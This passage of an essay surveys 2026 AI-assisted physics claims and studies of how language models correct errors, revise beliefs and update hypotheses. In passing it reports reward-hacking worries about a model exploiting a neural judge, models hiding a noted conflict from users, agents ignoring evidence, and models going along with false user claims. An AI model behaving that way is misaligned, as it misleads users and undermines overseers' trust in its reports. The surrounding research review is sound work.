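Fourteen months later, *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposed a quantum version of general relativity for empty space. Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist who also works on OpenAI's reasoning team, writes that he developed "several of the calculations and proofs" with GPT-6 Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens.

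The method starts with a region called a causal diamond, which contains every event that a signal from some starting point can reach and that can still send a signal to some later end point. Chandrasekaran describes the region by gravitational data on its boundary, which consists of paths of light. He solves some of Einstein's equations there and then turns the remaining quantities into quantum ones. For a single particle with position *q* and momentum *p*, this step means replacing ordinary multiplication, in which *qp* and *pq* are equal, with the rule

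*qp − pq = iħ*

where *i* is the square root of −1 and *ħ* is a very small constant of nature. Finally he joins the regions together.

Chandrasekaran gets a finite answer for a process in which gravitons, the quanta of gravity, appear and disappear in pairs, although the usual approximation gives an infinite one. A simpler calculation shows how this can happen. The integral of 1/(*x* + *g*) from *x* = 0 to *x* = 1 is ln[(1 + *g*)/*g*], or about 4.6 if *g* is 0.01. But expanding the fraction in powers of *g* first means integrating 1/*x*, which gives infinity. He also derives a known formula for the entropy of black holes and recovers Einstein's equations as an approximation.

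Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, calls this the work of a serious physicist that "doesn't even come close" to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, thinks the classical part looks sound, and has several objections to the rest:

- Since *qp* and *pq* are equal in a classical theory but differ in a quantum one, a single classical theory can lead to several quantum theories. There are also different ways to solve the equations on the boundary, and they probably give different results.
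- A theory of gravity must not depend on the coordinates anyone uses to label events. Chandrasekaran makes this an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies all his axioms.
- The black hole result doesn't count the microscopic states that are supposed to make up the entropy. It relies on a proof that, according to Oppenheim, assumes what it sets out to show.
- The derivation of Einstein's equations uses a quantum operator for energy that the paper never constructs.

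Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this approach and check the paper against them. Of the 21 they listed, they judged that the paper solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps 7, assumes 6 away and doesn't mention the other 7. Oppenheim hasn't checked every detail of their work, and he has a rival theory of his own. But that rivalry matters less because his objections name particular steps that other physicists can examine. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the paper as unverified and actively contested. Campos Ortiz's *Jonathan Oppenheim, experto en gravedad cuántica, advierte sobre el supuesto avance* (2026) reported on 6 December that Oppenheim was calling the claim of a breakthrough false.

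Even if every step is correct, this wouldn't be the case Altman described to Deutsch. Physicists had posed the problem long before, and the method follows an old programme of turning classical quantities into quantum ones. Chandrasekaran worked on it with the model for months, so GPT-6 Astra did not choose quantum gravity on its own and cannot explain such a choice.

People also supplied the problem in the other physics results of 2026. In November, the physicist Nathaniel Craig published work on defining the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and the forces between them, except gravity, on a grid of separate points. VentureBeat reports that Craig supplied a strategy and GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof. Craig calls the result more an answer in principle than in practice. Earlier, in February, an OpenAI model found a simple formula hidden in complicated expressions from particle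 physics. According to Anthropic (2026), people identified the problem and the model did the simplifying and generalising. Both results contribute to theoretical physics, but neither model replaced the framework it was given.

### What a pass or a failure would prove

Suppose a system trained on the texts available in 1911 found general relativity, with no hints and no later texts leaked into its training data. It would have created knowledge that was new to it, though not to us, and revised a framework without a teacher. This would refute the claim that machines can't do so. It would also count as knowledge creation in the strong sense of transforming a way of thinking, and it would make it hard to deny that the system could find something new to the world.

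A machine's failure to produce a new theory is harder to interpret than a success. It would show that the machine lacks general intelligence only if every general intelligence can produce a new theory. That is the strong form of the knowledge-creation condition, which is the claim in dispute.

Almost every physicist of 1911 would also have failed. Thousands of them had access to the same journals, and Max Planck, who had started quantum theory, advised Einstein not to work on gravity. Suppose that one generally intelligent physicist in 1,000 would pass, and that a system without general intelligence would pass once in 100,000 attempts. If we start out 50% confident that a system is generally intelligent, a pass should raise our confidence to about 99%, while a failure should lower it only very slightly. These figures are invented, but we would learn little from a failure on any test that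 nearly all intelligent people fail.

The second figure could also be far too low. Engineers might build a machine that is superb at finding physical theories but useless at everything else, much as AlphaFold specializes in predicting protein structures. A pass would then be weak evidence of breadth, so Hassabis is right to want a search for weak points as well.

Hassabis could reply that he is comparing machines with the human brain as a type, not with the average physicist. Einstein's brain had the same general design as everyone else's, so his success shows what that design can do. This is a reasonable standard for full AGI, but it has to apply to machines in the same way. If one model passed after the right training, its success would count for every model with the same design, including those that had failed.

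Einstein was one of thousands of physicists, so it would also be fairer to compare his success with the results of thousands of runs of a model. If engineers gave 1,000 copies of a model different reading and problems, and one copy found general relativity, the copies would have done about as well as the physicists of 1911. The other copies would also have to recognise that the theory was right, as many physicists eventually did. Engineers could test that separately by asking copies to pick out Einstein's theory from a hundred plausible wrong ones.

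## Do machines question what they have learned, and does it limit them when they do not?

Researchers have tested language models mostly on ordinary kinds of self-questioning, such as correcting a mistake, giving up a belief or dropping a hypothesis that the results contradict. Nearly all physicists can find a mistake in their own algebra, but very few could have discovered general relativity.

### Correcting errors

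In 2023, asking a language model to check its work usually made the work worse. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and then answer again, without telling them whether they had been right. On school maths problems, GPT-4 got 95.5% right at first, 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Its score rose to 97.5% when the researchers used the answer key to stop the reviewing at the first right answer, but this also meant that a right answer could never be changed to a wrong one. The models could easily write a new answer, but they couldn't tell whether the old one was right.

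Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, came soon afterwards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for correct final answers and for following a simple layout. During training the model began to write "wait" and go back over its steps, though nobody had shown it how to check its work. Its score on a hard American maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

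The rechecking may have contributed less to this than it seems. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined the passages that eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer. Over 90% of these passages left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The passages made up 17% to 48% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. However, this method misses any mistake that a model fixes before its first answer.

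d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of approach anywhere in the working, in more than a million examples. They found them in about 6%, and the changes seldom helped. When the researchers told a model to reconsider answers it was unsure of, though, its accuracy on a maths test rose by 8.4 points. These were small models, so the result is a poor guide to what the best ones do.

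Models can also overlook a mistake in their own text that they would correct in someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and calculated

*blind spot = 1 − (success when the mistake is the model's) / (success when it is the user's)*

Fourteen models without reasoning training were, on average, 64.5% less likely to recover from a mistake in their own reply than from the same mistake made by the user. A model that recovered from 80% of the user's mistakes would recover from about 28% of the same mistakes in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the difference, so these models had an ability they weren't using, like the people who solved Wason's problem after a short lesson. The mistakes in this test were planted, though, and may have been unusually easy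 to spot. When Tsui took errors that models had made and missed, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4% to 11%.

Engineers can train for this directly. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that their model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate checking model easily found flaws. They then had it mark each of its proofs and rewarded it by

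*reward = 0.76 × (quality of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of its self-assessment)*

The model earns nothing for a worthless proof that it calls perfect, but it earns 0.24 if it correctly explains what is wrong with the proof. The trained model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. This took a great deal of computing, because the model revised its proofs over up to 16 rounds and checked each one 64 times.

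Newer models also benefit, at least on some tasks, from reviewing their own answers without help, which failed in 2023. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on logic puzzles in which the solver must mark each of many statements true or false so that a list of conditions holds. Such puzzles are hard to solve but easy to check. The table compares results on these puzzles with results on multiple-choice reasoning questions.

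| Model | Logic puzzles, before and after review | Multiple choice, before and after review |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 27.8% → 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 35.0% → 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 39.0% → 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 42.0% → 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 84.0% → 85.1% |

On the puzzles, review almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one, but on the multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku did this slightly more often than it fixed a wrong answer. So models can now correct many of their own errors, and they do it best when they have a clear way to check their answers.

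### Giving up beliefs

How far should you change your mind when someone disagrees with you? Suppose a model is 80% sure that a city's latitude is *b* rather than *a*, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says *a*. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in *b* should become

*0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%*

It should be less sure but stick with *b*. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models questions like this and compared the results with Bayes' rule. The models gave too much weight to advice that disagreed with them. However, they were also less likely to change their first answer when they could see it. Google's Gemma 3 changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the researchers hid its first answer, but only 13.1% of the time when they showed it, even though seeing that answer added no information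 about the city.

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested belief revision with invented words, so that models couldn't rely on remembered facts. For example, a model might be told that atools normally glow and that Kitylu is an atool, conclude that Kitylu glows, and then be told that Kitylu is an exception. GPT-5.1, running without extended reasoning, was right about 97% of the time when new evidence supported its conclusion, but only 3.5% of the time when the evidence defeated it. GPT-5-mini identified 95% of such defeating updates as weakening its conclusion, yet dropped the conclusion in only 20% of cases.

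This looks more like a tendency than an inability. The difference between the two kinds of update was 67 points for the Chinese model Qwen3-32B, but only 1 point when it reasoned at length first. On a related task about categories and subcategories, GPT-5.1's difference fell from 94 points to 25. Reasoning doesn't always fix the problem, though, because GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model too. Sadhu and colleagues also did not test people, who tend to favour evidence for what they already think as well.

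Sometimes the false belief comes from the user. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into prompts ranging from neutral questions to demands for an article, with citations, supporting the claim. Reasoning raised accuracy by 2 to 11 points, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, and 37% to 70% when the demands were most insistent. The researchers read 240 answers that supported false claims and found that the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning in 57% of them. Some of these failures may therefore come from complying with the request despite that uncertainty.

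Models can also be too willing to give up what they learned in training. According to *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), when a document contradicted a model's training, most models usually adopted the document's answer, though GPT and Claude kept their own more often than the others. Gemini and two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of their explanation to the user. A model that always accepts what it read last is like the agent in AGM theory that has to accept every new sentence.

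The results are better when the new evidence is relevant and varies in strength. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports a test in which a model estimated a patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours. Stronger evidence that the patient was getting worse changed the estimate more in over 99% of cases, and irrelevant evidence changed it little. However, the model reacted more to bad news than to good news, which is a fault in a forecast.

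### Changing a hypothesis when the results go against it

A chemist who expects one metal in a solution but gets the wrong colour has to reconsider which metal is there. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran AI research agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight fields. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for instance to identify the ions in a solution or the layout of a hidden electrical circuit.

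In 68% of the records the researchers analysed, the agent gathered some evidence and then ignored it. It changed a belief because of a refutation in only 26%. The best agents scored nearly full marks on some simpler procedural tasks, but none reached 60% on the broadest versions of two hypothesis tasks.

The agents ignored evidence more often on the procedural tasks (82%) than on the hypothesis tasks (60%), so ignoring evidence did much less harm where the procedure was known. Two of the three models also lacked much of the chemistry they needed for one of the hypothesis tasks. The agents' failure to revise their hypotheses therefore may not fully explain why they did badly. The figures may also be out of date, since the models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS) all date from 2024 or 2025.

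In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) took 18 questions about gene activity in cells and secretly edited the data so that the evidence for the right answer disappeared or pointed to a different answer. Agents based on Claude answered 95% of the original questions correctly, but they also answered 83% correctly with no data at all, because they already knew the biology. In just 41% of cases, they answered the original question correctly, reacted when the evidence disappeared, and followed the evidence when it pointed to a different answer. In one run, an agent noticed that a gene was missing from the data and named it anyway, as "the only option left".

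This is close to a laboratory version of the medical machine with the textbooks of 1975, and the agent's high score doesn't show how it will perform where the textbooks are wrong. When Zhang and Li hid the names of the genes, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. So the agents could read the data, but in some runs their prior knowledge kept them from following it.

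In the agents' defence, a sensible biologist who found one dataset that contradicted decades of research would suspect the dataset first, and the edited files were in fact wrong. An agent that said so and kept the textbook answer would have been questioning the evidence, which also has some value, but it would have lost credit for not following the reversed data. This defence does not apply to the agent that named a missing gene without objecting.

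Researchers can make agents revise their beliefs more openly. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports that agents told only to plan moved from hypotheses to tests and evidence, but never explicitly updated a belief. They did so when a protocol required them to link each change of belief to a piece of evidence. But requiring agents to follow set reasoning steps doesn't always improve their results. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), an agent required to follow the steps of the scientific method while improving computer programs seemed more coherent, but got worse results than a simpler loop without those steps. An agent may not need to think about why it was wrong when a program's score immediately shows whether a change worked.

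Other tests come without instructions. ARC-AGI-3, from a foundation that Chollet co-founded, consists of small video games in which the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. A player who decides on the first level that red tiles are dangerous may have to drop the idea on the third. Success takes good guesses and a readiness to abandon them, so the games are a fair test of the second grade of self-questioning. They are a weaker test of framework revision, because their rules concern familiar things like objects, shapes and movement. None of these studies requires a model to give up an idea as basic as absolute simultaneity.

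### Questioning the goal

In nearly all this work, people set the standard of success and the machines did not revise it. DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward its reasoning model because it feared that the model would learn during training to exploit a neural network used as a judge. That is a good engineering reason, but under fixed rules the model improved its methods without having to evaluate whether the rules rewarded the right thing.

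*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that this matters in research, where objectives change along the way. A system with one fixed objective is likely to discard a strange result that should have made it reconsider the objective. Similarly, users of the heart drugs had to notice that a regular heartbeat was the wrong goal. The paper argues for this without measuring it, and there seems to be much less evidence about this grade than about the others.

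### Keeping what was revised

If a user persuades a model that one of its beliefs about ulcers is out of date, the correction lasts only for that conversation. When someone else starts a new conversation, the model gives the old answer because its weights never changed. Saved notes can carry the correction over, but only if the system finds the right note at the right time.

Changes to a model's weights last, but they can damage what the model already knew. For example, suppose a program that fits straight lines has learned *y = x*, which is right for the point (1, 1), and engineers then train it only on a new point, (2, 4). The standard method adjusts the line's slope and height together until it passes through the new point, giving *y = 1.8x + 0.4*. At *x* = 1, the program now predicts 2.2 instead of 1. The line *y = 3x − 2* passes through both points, and the program would have found it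 if the engineers had kept the old point in the training data.

Researchers call this **catastrophic forgetting**. Engineers can reduce it by mixing old examples with new ones, but then each correction takes more computation, and they have to decide which old examples to keep.

A network can also lose its ability to learn new things (**loss of plasticity**). In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and their colleagues published experiments in *Nature* in which a network learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, then two other kinds, and so on through thousands of pairs. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, although the later pairs weren't harder. A much simpler linear model achieves about 77%. The researchers prevented most of the decline by continually resetting a few of the least useful units to random values.

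Those networks were small and learned one narrow task after another, so the figures don't transfer directly to language models. But according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton still considers reliable continual learning an unsolved problem, and one that must be solved before the agents he wants can be built. He thinks a network gets most of its variety from its random starting values and becomes rigid as it learns, so a system has to keep renewing its structure to go on learning.

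### What machines can use instead

A machine that doesn't question itself may still get the right answer if something else catches its mistakes. One cheap method is to ask many times and take a vote. If three copies of a model are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right

*0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%*

of the time. Huang and colleagues found that on school maths problems an older ChatGPT model got 76.7% right with one answer and 88.2% with a vote among nine. When copies of the model criticised one another's answers instead, they scored 83.0% for the same number of answers. Here the vote did better than the debate, although it involves no questioning at all.

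Voting corrects mistakes that differ from copy to copy. If 10,000 copies all learned from the same textbook that bacteria can't live in the stomach, they will all vote for that mistake. So adding agents helps with slips and bad luck but does little to correct errors they all learned, which are the kind the argument from error is about, unless some agents start from different assumptions or gather new evidence.

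Lean, a proof checker, rejects an invalid step no matter how many agents accept it, which is one reason AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for ordinary reasoning, in which an outside monitor detects errors and the model repairs them. In the four small open models it studied, the main problem was failing to detect mistakes. But even when the models were told where a mistake was, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems, so detection wasn't their only difficulty. And no checker could have told doctors in 1975 that their theory of ulcers was wrong, since somebody had to doubt the theory enough to run the tests.

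Retraining can remove even a basic mistake that every copy shares, but only if people have found it first. A machine with good checkers and frequent retraining might therefore handle almost everything people ask of it without much self-questioning. It would be less capable mainly where a basic assumption is false, no quick test shows it, and nobody outside the machine has noticed. Such cases are rare in ordinary tasks but common in research. Zhang and Li's results are consistent with this, because their agents lost little on the original questions but often failed once the data disagreed with what they knew.

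### When people do the questioning

The ECCV panel, which described AI progress as a loop of training and human diagnosis, asks how much of that loop a machine could carry out itself. A future system might identify gaps in its own knowledge, decide what evidence it needs, check what it has learned and update itself without losing old abilities.

Until then, one could call the model and its engineers together a generally intelligent system. The same is true of a pocket calculator and a mathematician, though nobody would credit the calculator with general intelligence. To learn about the machine itself, we have to ask what it can do without its engineers.

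People also need help to correct what they have learned. A doctor who worked alone with the textbooks of 1975 would probably have prescribed antacids for the rest of her career. Doctors were able to change because they could read the new evidence, weigh it against what they had been taught and decide that Warren and Marshall were right. Engineers can retrain a model on new textbooks without the model weighing anything, and the retraining would work about as well if the new textbooks were false.

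A model that reads the evidence during a conversation and changes its advice is much more like the doctor. Experiments on belief revision show that current models can do this some of the time, and that they do it better when they reason first. But the doctor still holds the revised view the next morning. A model with notes could do the same if it decided for itself which corrections to write down and later trusted them for good reasons. Until it does that reliably, we can credit the model alone with much of what it can do today, but not with keeping its knowledge up to date.
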